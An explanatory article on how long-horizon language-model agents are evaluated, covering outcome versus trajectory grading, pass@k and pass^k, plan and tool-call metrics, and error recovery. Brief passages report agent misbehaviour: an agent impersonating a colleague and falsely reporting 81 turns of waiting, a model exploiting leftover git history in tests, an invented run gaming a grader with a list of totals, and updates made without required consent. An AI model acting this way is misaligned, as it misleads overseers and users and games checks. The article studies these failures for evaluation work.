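# Trajectory reliability in long-horizon language-model agents: solving a task while leaving the usual solution path

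## Agents, trajectories and what counts as the intended path

Trajectory reliability is the degree to which a language-model agent takes sound steps through a long task, regardless of whether its final answer is right. An agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a database, a browser or a command line. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers and search the web, but most benchmarks record only whether the agent completed the task correctly. Two agents can therefore get the same score even if one followed the designers' intended procedure and the other guessed, skipped a required check, or found a better method that nobody had planned for.

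A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns it into an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists the harness's jobs as building the model's context, calling tools, tracking state, and scheduling checks and recovery. At each step, the harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the history so far. The model returns a message or a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the tool and adds the result, called the observation, to the history, which the model uses to produce its next step. Many agents also write out some reasoning between tool calls, a pattern known as ReAct and described in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025). Because every step starts from the whole history, an early mistake can stay in the model's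 input for the rest of the run.

The trajectory is the full record of one run: the tool calls, their arguments and results, and the agent's messages. Wang and colleagues write it as an alternating sequence of states, actions and observations, x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂ and so on. In one trajectory they discuss, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. A grader that looked only at the end of the run would have found that the repository was missing, with no sign of how the run went wrong.

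That run took 98 agent actions and 22 minutes but made only two changes to outside systems, one reason Wang and colleagues set no step count at which a task becomes "long-horizon". They use the term for tasks whose outcome depends on retaining state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems over repeated interactions. Run lengths vary widely between studies. Tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of everyday and professional software work, take about 20 tool-calling turns on average, according to *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026). Runs in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, has time budgets of up to eight hours. Run length is also a poor measure of what a task required, since repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty.

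### Grading the outcome and grading the trajectory

Outcome grading scores only the final answer or the final state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses outcome grading for customer-service tasks. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent may take at most 30 actions. The designers worded each task so that the rules and the customer's wishes allow exactly one correct final database, and a program compares the database after the run with that one. A further check searches the agent's messages for figures that the customer needed, such as a refund total. A run scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the conversation is worded or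 the order of the look-ups.

Trajectory grading scores an agent's steps as well as, or instead of, the outcome. *DynSTEER* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents stage by stage, lists planning decisions, tool calls and recoveries from error as the material to grade. Benchmarks have been moving toward trajectory grading, according to *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of language models as graders, although τ-bench and its successor still compare final databases.

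Evaluators disagree about how much of an agent's path a grader should check. In one post, Anthropic warns against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate, and says it is often better to grade what the agent produced. The sample graders in that post still include required tool calls and a cap on the number of turns, so Anthropic objects mainly to prescribing an order. The best argument for checking the steps comes from Yao and colleagues, whose own benchmark grades outcomes. They concede that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent can process a return without getting the customer confirmation that the policy requires and still leave the database exactly as the grader expects.

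### Repeated runs and long runs

An agent that solves a task once may fail on the next attempt, because the model samples its output at random and small differences early in a run change what happens later. Evaluators therefore run the same task several times and report either pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work that requires consistency.

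If an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs on a task and the runs are independent, the probability that three runs all fail is 0.2³ = 0.008, so pass@3 is 99.2%. The probability that all three succeed is 0.8³ = 0.512, so pass^3 is 51.2%. Pass@3 suits a programmer who can try three patches and keep the one that works, while pass^3 is more useful to a customer-service department, which needs the agent to succeed every time.

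Evaluators don't know the true success rate, so they estimate it from repeated runs. If c of n runs succeeded, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The estimate of pass@k is one minus the share of groups that contain only failures. Four successes in five runs give an estimate of 4/10, or 40%, for pass^3 and 100% for pass@3, which shows how coarse the estimates are for a single task.

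Benchmarks report these figures as averages over many tasks, which can hide how much success varies between tasks. An agent that always solves four tasks out of five and never solves the fifth also has an 80% success rate, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 80%. In 2024 experiments by Yao and colleagues, the best model, GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks per run, and its pass^8 was a little under 25%. If the model had had the same 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Evidently, it solved some tasks reliably and others almost never, and neither average shows which tasks it solved only some of the time.

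Runs may also not be independent of one another. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of code changes) left over from earlier trials. A shared fault, such as a memory shortage, can make several runs fail together.

The same multiplication applies inside a single run. If each step succeeds with probability p and any error makes the run fail, then a run of N steps succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls below 50% at step 69 and is about 37% at 100 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for length, showing that success falls to a level s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% moves the 50% point from 69 steps to about 693, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test matters a great deal on a long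 one.

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that the agent never repairs one. Real runs violate these assumptions in ways that can make success either less or more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of numbers and a list of entries to add up, so that no planning was necessary, and the accuracy of single turns still fell as the run went on. When they inserted wrong answers into the earlier history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show this sensitivity to past mistakes. Wang and colleagues illustrate how repair can make success more likely, using rates they chose themselves. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that carries an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps.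 If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an existing error, about six in ten survive.

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that, much as in the simple formula, an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. He later revised this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the risk probably falls as the task proceeds, so that agents do better on very long tasks than a constant rate predicts. This need not contradict Sinha and colleagues. Runs in trouble tend to fail early, so the average risk among the remaining runs can fall even if no individual run becomes safer. The 37% figure is a baseline for comparison, but a bad forecast for any particular agent.

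### Three meanings of "intended path"

A researcher who reports that an agent left the intended path may mean that it departed from common practice, a plan, or a set of rules.

Lee defines a task's canonical path as the set of tools that more than half of the successful runs used. Lee presents this set as a description of common practice and does not claim that each tool is necessary or that together they are sufficient. A working method that only a minority of successful runs used therefore counts as a departure.

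A reference path is a solution that the benchmark's designers wrote in advance. For AssetOpsBench, an industrial benchmark that Lee contrasts with the canonical approach, human experts specified the correct reasoning and sequence of actions for each task. Experts can supply knowledge that most runs may lack, but writing the paths takes expert labour. *DynSTEER* points out that open environments often allow several valid routes, so a grader that matches runs against only one of them penalises the rest. Some written solutions don't require the agent to take the same steps. τ-bench's annotators list a correct run's database changes only to define the final state, and Anthropic recommends reference solutions as proof that a task is solvable and that its graders work.

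Rules limit what the agent may do but usually don't prescribe a route. Wang and colleagues describe a task by its goal, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent has authority to take, and a budget. An agent completes the task if it reaches the goal, but it does so in compliance with policy only if it also had authority for every action and kept the conditions. In the airline part of τ-bench, for example, the agent must list the details of a change and obtain an explicit "yes" before it updates a booking, and it may not change the flights on a basic economy ticket. The booking software does not enforce the basic economy rule, so compliance depends on the agent.

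A run can meet one of the three standards and fail another. If most successful runs skip the confirmation, skipping it matches common practice but breaks the rules. A measure built from tool names cannot detect the omission, because a confirmation is a message, not a tool call. An agent can also ignore the experts' plan without breaking any rule.

### Four kinds of departure

This example is invented, but it uses the tools and rules of the τ-bench airline domain. A customer with an economy ticket wants to fly a day later on the same route. She gives the agent her user ID, reservation number and the card she wants to pay with. On the reference path, the agent retrieves the reservation, searches for direct flights on the new date, tells her the flight and the extra cost, waits for her "yes", and updates the booking. She then asks what the trip has cost in total. The grader compares the database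 with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for the correct total.

On a legitimate alternative route, the agent departs from the reference path but does nothing wrong. Suppose the agent also retrieves the customer's profile, searches one-stop flights, offers her both direct and one-stop options, and books the direct flight she chooses. The final database is the same as on the reference path. Some other legitimate routes produce a different database. If she bought the ticket that morning, the rules allow the agent to cancel it and make a new booking. She would travel on the flight she wanted, but the database would contain a cancelled reservation and a new one, so the outcome grader would fail the run.

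A wasteful or fragile route reaches the right result through unnecessary work or luck. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), a paper on software agents, describes correct results reached through "inefficient, fragile, or poorly grounded routes". The wasteful version of the booking run repeats the same search nine times. In the fragile version, the customer mentions a flight number she half remembers, and the agent puts her on that flight without searching. The flight exists and has a free seat, so the run passes. Repeated runs would tend to expose the weakness if the customer's memory or the number of free seats varied between them.

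A rule-breaking route reaches the goal through a step the agent had no permission to take. Here the agent makes all the expected tool calls but updates the booking without waiting for the customer's "yes". She would have agreed, and the database is correct. Researchers call such a run a corrupt success. Other breaches are visible in the final state. For example, if the agent had changed the flights on a basic economy ticket, the database would have differed from the expected one.

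On a route that exploits the scoring, the agent satisfies the grader without doing the work the grader was meant to measure. In the booking example, the agent changes the flight properly, but when the customer asks for the total, it lists a dozen possible totals, one for each fare in its search results. The grader's text search finds the correct figure among them, but the customer still does not know what she paid.

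| Invented run | Database and required total | Tool calls against the reference path | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative: also searches one-stop flights | Pass | Mismatch | Pass |
| Fragile: books a half-remembered flight without a search | Pass | Mismatch | Pass |
| Rule-breaking: updates without a "yes" | Pass | Match | Breach |
| Exploits the scoring: lists a dozen totals | Pass | Match | Pass |

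Comparing runs with the reference path flags both the harmless alternative and the fragile run, but misses the other two. None of the three checks catches the list of totals, so someone has to read the messages and judge whether they answer the customer's question.

Some runs are hard to classify even after a careful reading. The airline's rules forbid changing flights on a basic economy ticket but allow a change of cabin on any ticket. An agent could therefore move a basic economy passenger up to economy and then change her flights, and each step would be allowed when it happens. Whether this is good service or evasion depends on whether one follows the rule's wording or its purpose. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 used a gap in the policy to solve a flight-booking problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The run failed the test as written, but Anthropic considered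 the result better for the user, though an airline with such a policy might well object.

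## How planning and tool use are scored

Few evaluators can read every run as closely as such cases require, so they usually divide an agent's work into capabilities and score each one separately. In *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) distinguish core capabilities, such as planning and tool use, from benchmarks for particular applications (web browsing, software engineering) and from tests of generalist agents. They also review differences in benchmark design and the software developers use to run evaluations. According to a summary in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the 2025 version of the survey listed planning, tool use, self-reflection and memory as the four fundamental capabilities.

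Mohammadi and colleagues separate what evaluators measure from how they measure it. Evaluators can measure the agent's behaviour as a user would see it, its capabilities, its reliability and its safety. Their methods differ in the data, how scores are calculated, the environment, and whether the agent answers fixed inputs or interacts with someone. This survey lists collaboration between agents as a capability where the other lists self-reflection, but both include planning and tool use.

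Planning and tool use are the capabilities closest to an agent's path, because a trajectory is largely an ordered list of tool calls. Mohammadi and colleagues reserve "tool use" for a single call and treat the choice and order of several calls as planning. In practice, the two overlap. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, point out that planning decides when the agent calls a tool, while the tool's output enters memory and may change the plan. If an agent searches for flights on the wrong date, the same wrong argument could come from misunderstanding the tool's date format, failing to look up the reservation, or losing track of what the customer said.

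### Scoring a single tool call

An agent has to decide whether it needs a tool, choose one, and fill in its parameters. Mohammadi and colleagues describe metrics for each decision, but even a perfect score on any of them leaves some questions about the agent's tool use unanswered.

| Metric | What the grader checks | What a perfect score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation accuracy | Whether the agent was right to call a tool or to refrain | Which tool it called |
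| Tool selection accuracy | Whether it chose the right tool from a list | What it passed to the tool |
| Parameter-name F1 | How far the parameter names in the call overlap with the required ones | Whether the values are right |
| Syntax-tree check | Whether the call has the right structure | Whether the call works and whether its values fit the task |
| Execution check | What happens when a program runs the call | Whether the task needed that call at that point |

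F1 is a standard measure of overlap between two lists. Precision is the share of the agent's items that appear in the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference items that the agent produced. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a flight search requires an origin, a destination and a date, and the agent supplies an origin, a destination and a cabin class, then precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. An agent that supplies all three required parameters but gets the date wrong still scores 1 on parameter names, so an evaluator has to check the values as well.

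A syntax-tree check splits a call into its parts (the function, the parameter names, the values) without running it. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* uses this method because it scales easily to thousands of functions. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that a well-formed call can still contain an invented value. Running the call exposes some of these errors, since a real booking system will reject a reservation number that doesn't exist. But a call with a valid but incorrect value will still run, such as a search for Tuesday's flights when the customer asked for Wednesday's.

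Some collections contain too many tools to list in a prompt, so a search program has to find the relevant ones first. Evaluators score this step by where the right tool appears in the search results. Under mean reciprocal rank, a query scores 1/3 if the first correct tool is in third place, and the final score is the average over all queries. Another measure, NDCG, scores how well the program ranks all the relevant tools when a task needs more than one.

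### Scoring a set or chain of calls

To grade several calls together, an evaluator needs a reference path. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) provides such paths for 5,670 user requests, using 1,228 working tools from areas such as travel, finance and music. Most paths contain between three and just over ten calls. The reference is an unordered set for "parallel" tasks, where the calls don't depend on each other, but order matters in "sequential" tasks, where one call's output feeds the next. Each parallel task has a simple wording, in which the user's request is explicit (hotels sorted by review score), and a hard wording, in which it is only implied (hotels "with good record").

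He and colleagues report several scores for each model:

- Exact match is the share of requests for which the model chose exactly the reference tools. It ignores the arguments.
- Inclusion is the proportion of the reference tools that the model chose.
- Usage measures whether the arguments match the reference.
- Accuracy measures whether the final answer matches the reference answer, in the opinion of an LLM judge.

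A model that calls all four reference tools and one unnecessary extra gets full marks for inclusion and zero for exact match. The extra call might be a harmless precaution or a sign of confusion, and He et al. found both. One model, asked about Zurich airport, also fetched the codes of every airport in the database. In other cases, models called railway tools to answer a question about flights.

The wording of the request made a large difference. Claude-4 matched the reference tools exactly on 84.6% of simple parallel requests but only 44.5% of hard ones. Performance also fell as the reference path grew longer, most steeply between three and five tools.

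The gap between exact match and accuracy is more informative about departures from the usual path. On the hard requests, GPT-5-mini chose exactly the reference tools 15.5% of the time but answered correctly 38.0% of the time. Even if every exact match led to a correct answer, the model answered at least 22.5% of the requests correctly with a different set of tools, which is at least 59% of its correct answers. Some of these may be legitimate alternative routes, and others may involve a redundant call. He and colleagues note that models can answer from what they learned in training even when they call the wrong tools, and the judge may have accepted some wrong answers. The published averages don't separate these explanations.

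Moving closer to the reference path didn't always improve the answers either. When He and colleagues let Claude-4 reason and act over several turns in the ReAct pattern, its exact-match score on the hard requests rose from 44.5% to 46.3%, but its accuracy fell from 51.7% to 41.8%. On sequential tasks, both scores rose slightly.

TRAJECT-Bench probably understates how often real agents find other valid routes. He et al. removed duplicate tools to give each request a clear reference path, whereas a company's own software may offer several ways to look up the same record. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from past runs, observes that the benchmark mainly requires a model to predict its calls all at once, with every tool description in the prompt. A high exact-match score therefore does not show what the agent would do if a tool returned an error or if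 it had to find the tools itself. The published results come from 2025 models, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the gap between the two measures comes from the test's design and could appear with any model.

### From single calls to conversations

The Berkeley leaderboard combines single tool calls with longer interactions. Its fourth version, from July 2025, gives 40% of the weight to agentic tasks (web search and memory) and 30% to conversations with several turns. Single calls written by experts, single calls contributed by users, and requests that no available tool suits each count for 10%. The multi-turn tests date from the third version and, according to LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3*, check both the final state of the simulated system and the path of execution. The 1,000 test cases in that version include controlling a vehicle, trading and managing files.

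The category scores show that a model's performance on single calls reveals little about its performance in a conversation. LLM Reference's *BFCL* reproduces entries from the official April 2026 table, in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on the expert-written single calls.

| Model | Expert-written single calls | Multi-turn | Web search | Memory | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
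| GLM-4.6 | 87.6% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 55.7% | 72.4% |
| o3 | 81.9% | 62.3% | 50.5% | 51.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9% | 28.1% | 75.5% | 45.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.3% | 44.6% | 50.5% | 19.4% | 52.2% |

GPT-5.2 scores less than half as much as o3 on the multi-turn tests but is much better at web search. Qwen3-235B has the best single-call score of the four models and the lowest overall score. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, since GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6 used their built-in function-call formats, while o3 and Qwen3-235B wrote their calls as ordinary text. The table also doesn't include models released since April. Still, the single-call scores alone would have given a buyer no reason to prefer o3 to GPT-5.2 for a customer-service job.

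The overall score, by contrast, averages out these differences. An agent could get the same 56% by being mediocre at everything or by being excellent at searching and poor at conversation.

### Scoring a plan

A plan is valid if the agent can carry out each step in the state that the earlier steps leave behind, and if the final state meets the goal and every constraint. This definition doesn't require a reference plan, so it treats all working plans alike. However, the evaluator has to write down the constraints and the effect of each action precisely enough for a program to check them, which is feasible for a travel itinerary but much harder for a research project. Validity is also all-or-nothing, so some evaluators give partial credit using the step success rate. This is the percentage of a plan's steps that execute without failing, so a plan made of irrelevant steps can still score 100%.

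Many benchmarks instead compare the agent's plan with a reference plan. T-Eval, an early example, compared the sets of tools in the two plans and scored how closely the agent's next call matched the expected one at each step. Other benchmarks represent a plan as a graph, with a node for each tool call and an edge from each call to the next. Node F1 measures the overlap between the two plans' nodes, and edge F1 measures the overlap between their edges.

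An invented plan for changing a flight has four steps: retrieve the reservation (R), search for flights (F), look up the customer's saved payment cards (C), and update the booking (U). The reference plan is R→F→C→U, with edges R→F, F→C and C→U. The search and the card look-up both need information from the reservation, but neither needs the other, so R→C→F→U works equally well. None of its edges (R→C, C→F and F→U) appears in the reference, so precision and recall are both zero. The formula for edge F1 is then undefined, and graders count it as 0.

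A second agent makes the plan R→F→C and never updates the booking. Both of the plan's edges match the reference, so precision is 1 and recall is 2/3. Its edge F1 is 2 × 1 × 2/3 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.80. This plan fails the customer but scores higher than the plan that works, which scores 0.

| Invented plan | Node F1 | Edge F1 | Normalised edit distance (lower is better) | Changes the flight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
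| R→F→C→U (reference) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Yes |
| R→C→F→U (valid reordering) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| R→F→C (unfinished) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.25 | No |

Edit distance, another common measure, counts how many insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one plan into the other. Dividing this count by the length of the longer plan gives a number between 0 and 1. The reordered plan needs two changes and the unfinished plan needs one, so this measure also ranks the unfinished plan higher.

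Evaluators can avoid the problem by drawing an arrow only where one step depends on another. The reference would then require F and C to come after R, and U to come after both. A grader that checked these four conditions would give the two working plans full marks. Someone would still have to identify the dependencies, and a missing or unnecessary arrow would distort every score based on the reference.

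Node F1 scores this example correctly, but only because the unfinished plan lacks a tool. A plan that updated the booking before looking up the card would still have a node F1 of 1. Even a perfect edge F1 shows only that the sequence of tools is correct, not that the agent supplied the right arguments or read the results correctly.

Progress rate measures how far an agent advanced towards the goal. Mohammadi and colleagues trace it to AgentBoard, a 2024 benchmark that compares the agent's trajectory with the expected one. In a simple version, the evaluator lists checkpoints and reports the share that the agent reached. If each of the four booking steps is a checkpoint, the unfinished plan scores 0.75 and both working plans score 1. This method allows different routes between checkpoints but ignores what happens along the way. An agent that scores 0.75 might be one call from finishing, or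 it might have cancelled the customer's ticket by mistake and be unable to recover.

### Recurring failures in plans and calls

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collects the failures described in 27 papers on 19 benchmarks. It groups more than sixty named errors into six clusters: faulty tool calls, plans that violate constraints, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, safety failures, and flaws in the benchmarks themselves.

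The tool errors they describe include invented function names, wrong argument values and repeated calls. When the user leaves out a required value, models also tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking for it. Scoring against a reference path that contains only tool calls misses this error, just as it misses a skipped confirmation.

Planning failures often arise when an agent has to satisfy many constraints at once. In TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark of multi-day trips, GPT-4 produced a plan that met every constraint only 0.6% of the time, though it met individual constraints far more often. A later reasoning model, o1-preview, reached about 10%, and the best system that combined a model with formal checking software reached about 65%. Meeting every constraint is harder partly because the chances of meeting each one multiply, as the chances of completing each step do in a long run.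 An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 independent constraints would meet all of them about 12% of the time. Albayaydh and colleagues also cite agents that lost track of the overall task while working on one part of it, or failed to look up information when they needed it.

General AgentBench (2026) is a broader test that Albayaydh and colleagues discuss under planning. It gave ten leading agents more computation in two ways, by letting them reason longer and by sampling several trajectories per task. Neither reliably improved the results. Longer reasoning stopped helping once the agent's context filled up, and agents could not reliably tell which of their sampled trajectories had solved the task. This matters for pass@k because a successful attempt among several is of little use to a user who cannot identify it.

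From these studies, Albayaydh and colleagues conclude that agents that are competent at separate skills do not reliably succeed at whole tasks. The Berkeley category scores fit that conclusion. But theirs is a narrative review, and they did not rerun any experiments, so its agreement with the original papers is not independent confirmation. They also suggest that the chance of an error-free run falls faster with length than a constant failure rate would predict, because agents rarely undo early mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's later estimate that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on, and the review contains no new measurements that would settle the question.

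### When the path and the outcome give different rankings

*EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored both the outcome and the trajectory of the same agents on the same security puzzles. In each puzzle, the agent must break into a test system or decode a file to find a hidden string called a flag. In the first round, eight models attempted 48 puzzles three times each, with limits of 30 steps and 20 minutes per run.

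To score the outcome, Guo and colleagues used a program that awarded points for subtasks, then averaged the total (out of 10) over the three runs. They also grouped the subtasks into phases, which gives a form of progress rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 91.7% in the opening phase, when the agent gathers information about its target. In the phase where the agent has to exploit the weakness it found, Sonnet scored 27.1% and Terra scored 76.7%. A final success rate would have shown that Terra did better overall, but not in which phases.

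Guo and colleagues used the eight models to judge the trajectory. Each judge read a run alongside a reference for the task and gave up to 20 points for each of five qualities: combining information, reasoning, using tools, choosing a sensible path and recovering from errors. A judge's rating counted for more if it had solved the task better than the other judges. With eight judges and no ties, the best solver's rating counts for 8/36 of the total, or 22%, and the worst solver's for 1/36.

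All eight models scored lowest on choosing a path and recovering from errors. The judges named the planning strategy as the main cause of 42% of 183 failed runs. The overall rankings by outcome and by trajectory were similar, but two pairs of adjacent models swapped places.

| Model | Outcome (0–10) | Puzzles solved at least once | Trajectory score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 6.36 | 62.5% | 67.9 |
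| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.10 | 54.2% | 71.5 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 5.28 | 45.8% | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 4.97 | 41.7% | 65.0 |

DeepSeek Flash solved more puzzles than Luna, and Qwen solved more than DeepSeek Pro, but in both pairs the judges preferred the path of the model that solved fewer. Guo and colleagues treat the two scores as complementary, and the results are consistent with agents that work soundly but fail at the end.

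However, the evidence for a real difference in path quality is limited. Only two of the 28 pairs of models reversed order, and the outcome gaps in those pairs are about 0.3 points out of 10. The judges may also have favoured a familiar style. Luna is an OpenAI model, and so were three of the eight judges, including the two best solvers overall, whose ratings would tend to carry extra weight. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out bias in the judging.

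The two scores also cover different runs. The outcome score averages all three attempts at each puzzle, whereas the judges read only one, choosing the highest-scoring success if any attempt succeeded. This choice doesn't easily explain the reversals, because DeepSeek Flash and Qwen had more successes among the runs the judges read. But it limits what a high trajectory score can show about reliability, because when some attempts at a puzzle succeeded and others failed, the judges never read the failures. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best trajectory score, 83.0, and solved 81% of the puzzles at least once, but it solved only 52% of the puzzles in all three attempts.

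## How self-reflection, memory and changing environments are scored

The judges in *EvoProbe* gave each run a single mark for recovering from errors, but an agent can fail to recover because it doesn't notice the error, misreads the cause, or has forgotten what the customer asked for. Sometimes the agent made no error, but circumstances changed after it made its plan. Evaluators test these cases under the headings of self-reflection, memory and changing environments.

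### Self-reflection

Self-reflection is an agent's ability to notice its own mistakes, diagnose their causes and repair the damage. Suppose a customer wants to fly on Wednesday and the agent searches Tuesday's flights. The agent notices the error if it sees that the results are for the wrong day, and diagnoses it if it works out that it misread the request and that the search tool is working properly. To repair the error, it has to search again and discard the earlier results. An agent can show one of these abilities without showing the others. For example, an agent that happens to reread the request and then searches for Wednesday has repaired the mistake without any sign of having noticed it.

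Some methods, such as Reflexion, have the agent write a critique of a failed attempt and use it in the next one. If the agent learns from a grader that it failed, an improvement on the next attempt doesn't show that it can correct itself unaided, because the grader detected the failure. A second attempt can also raise the score without any correction. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task (pass@1) would reach 84% (pass@2) by making an independent second attempt at the tasks it failed. Without a grader, the agent would have to identify its own failures, and it might also change correct answers to wrong ones.

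Feedback that any agent would receive during the work, such as an error message from the booking system, doesn't raise this problem. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) defines self-recovery as resolving an error through the agent's own later reasoning and actions, without additional outside help. The study covers 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs, most from desktop tasks and the rest from web browsing. For each error, it records when the error began, when the agent visibly recognised it (if it ever did) and when the agent had resolved it. In one run, the agent had to enter a departure airport on an airline's website. It selected the browser's address bar by mistake at step 3, typed "SEA" there at step 4, recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8.

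The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, or 52%. Recovery was more common on desktop tasks (55%) than on web tasks (33%), where a different model ran the agent. Recovery usually took two or three steps, but the slowest took 78. Where recognition was visible, it tended to come about one step after the error, but the time from recognition to repair varied much more. In 172 of the recoveries, nearly a quarter, the annotators could not identify a separate moment of recognition. A test based only on statements such as "I made a mistake" would have missed these. Duan and colleagues also count a valid alternative route as a recovery, so an agent has to resume making progress but does not have to return to its original path.

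Agents completed the task more often when they fixed all their errors than when they fixed only some or none. Among 727 runs with at least one error, the completion rate was 60.0% when agents fixed every error, 18.0% when they fixed some and 20.6% when they fixed none. Some agents therefore reached the goal without resolving any recorded error. The rate for partial recovery is low partly because every run in that group had at least two errors, since a run with a single error can only fall into the "all" or "none" group. Harder tasks may also cause more errors and make each one harder to fix.

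Duan and colleagues suggest that agents also learn from their recoveries. After recovering from one error, an agent recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. This difference may also arise because some types of error, such as typing into the wrong field, are easy to fix every time. And in every same-type case, the agent had repeated a type of error it had already fixed, so whatever it learned did not stop the error from recurring.

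Recovery rates depend heavily on the model and on what evaluators count. *ReflectPO* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to recover, reports errors in 96% of τ²-bench runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and in 79% of its multi-turn Berkeley runs. It also reports that the model later corrected 18.7% of its erroneous steps. Duan and colleagues treat repeated failed attempts as one error, whereas a count of erroneous steps may include each attempt, which gives more weight to long series of failures. Final success rates are a poor measure of recovery. In *ParaRecover* (2026), a test of how agents handle errors when they call several tools in parallel, the models scored below 70 on average, even though every model's pass@1 was above 89%.

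An evaluator can test whether a model notices and diagnoses failures, separately from whether it can repair them, by asking it to examine a recorded run. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,821 runs from six kinds of task, including text adventures, household chores and group travel planning, whose average lengths range from 6 to 107 steps. The model answers whether the run contains a failure worth addressing, in which steps it occurred, and what went wrong. Before the last question, the model is told which steps contain the failure, so a mistake in locating it can't affect the diagnosis.

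| Question about the recorded run | Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a failure? | Accuracy | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Where is it? | Average overlap with the true steps (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| What kind of failure is it? | Accuracy | 45.1% | 55.8% |

The overlap is the number of steps in both ranges divided by the number in either. If the failure covers steps 10–19 and the model answers 12–21, the ranges share 8 of 12 steps, so the overlap is 0.67. When Huang and colleagues required a correct answer to the first question, an overlap of at least 0.6 and then a correct diagnosis, both models passed on fewer than 30% of the runs. The high scores for noticing failures are less impressive than they look because the researchers chose runs for their failures, so a model that always answered "yes" would probably do well. On travel planning, where the failures were subtler,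 accuracy fell to 60% and 66%. Both models are also well behind current ones.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether a good diagnosis helps an agent avoid the same kind of failure. The agent first learns from a recorded failure. It then takes over another recorded run just before a similar failure would occur, and the test is whether it avoids that failure in the remaining steps. For errors confined to one step, agents avoided the failure in 48.5% of tests when the model had answered all three questions about the first run correctly, and in 37.3% of the other tests. When the model had at least found the right steps, the rate was 34.6%, slightly lower than in the rest of the tests. Excluding the fully correct cases from this group leaves 382 tests in which the model found the right steps but misdiagnosed the cause, and agents avoided the failure in only about 21% of these. The tasks differ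 in difficulty, so the figures don't prove that the misdiagnosis did the harm, but a confident wrong explanation could well be worse for the next run than no explanation.

### Memory

An agent may need to remember a fact that someone told it, a change it made itself, or an instruction that still applies. Tests of recall are the most common. Mohammadi and colleagues describe tests in which the agent is given a conversation of 40 turns or more, and in one case over 600, and then answers a question about a detail from near the beginning. Evaluators score the share of facts the agent recalls correctly, or whether it contradicts itself between turns. Planning hardly affects the result because the agent only has to state the fact. But an agent that can repeat a customer's seat preference when asked may still ignore it when choosing a seat.

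Tracking its own changes is harder for an agent, because the right answer keeps changing. An agent that has charged a customer's card must not charge it again an hour later. The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues isolates this tracking ability by removing the need to plan. An agent can often look up the current state with a tool, so an evaluator has to decide whether to allow that. If the tool is available, the test may mainly measure whether the agent thinks to check, rather than what it remembers.

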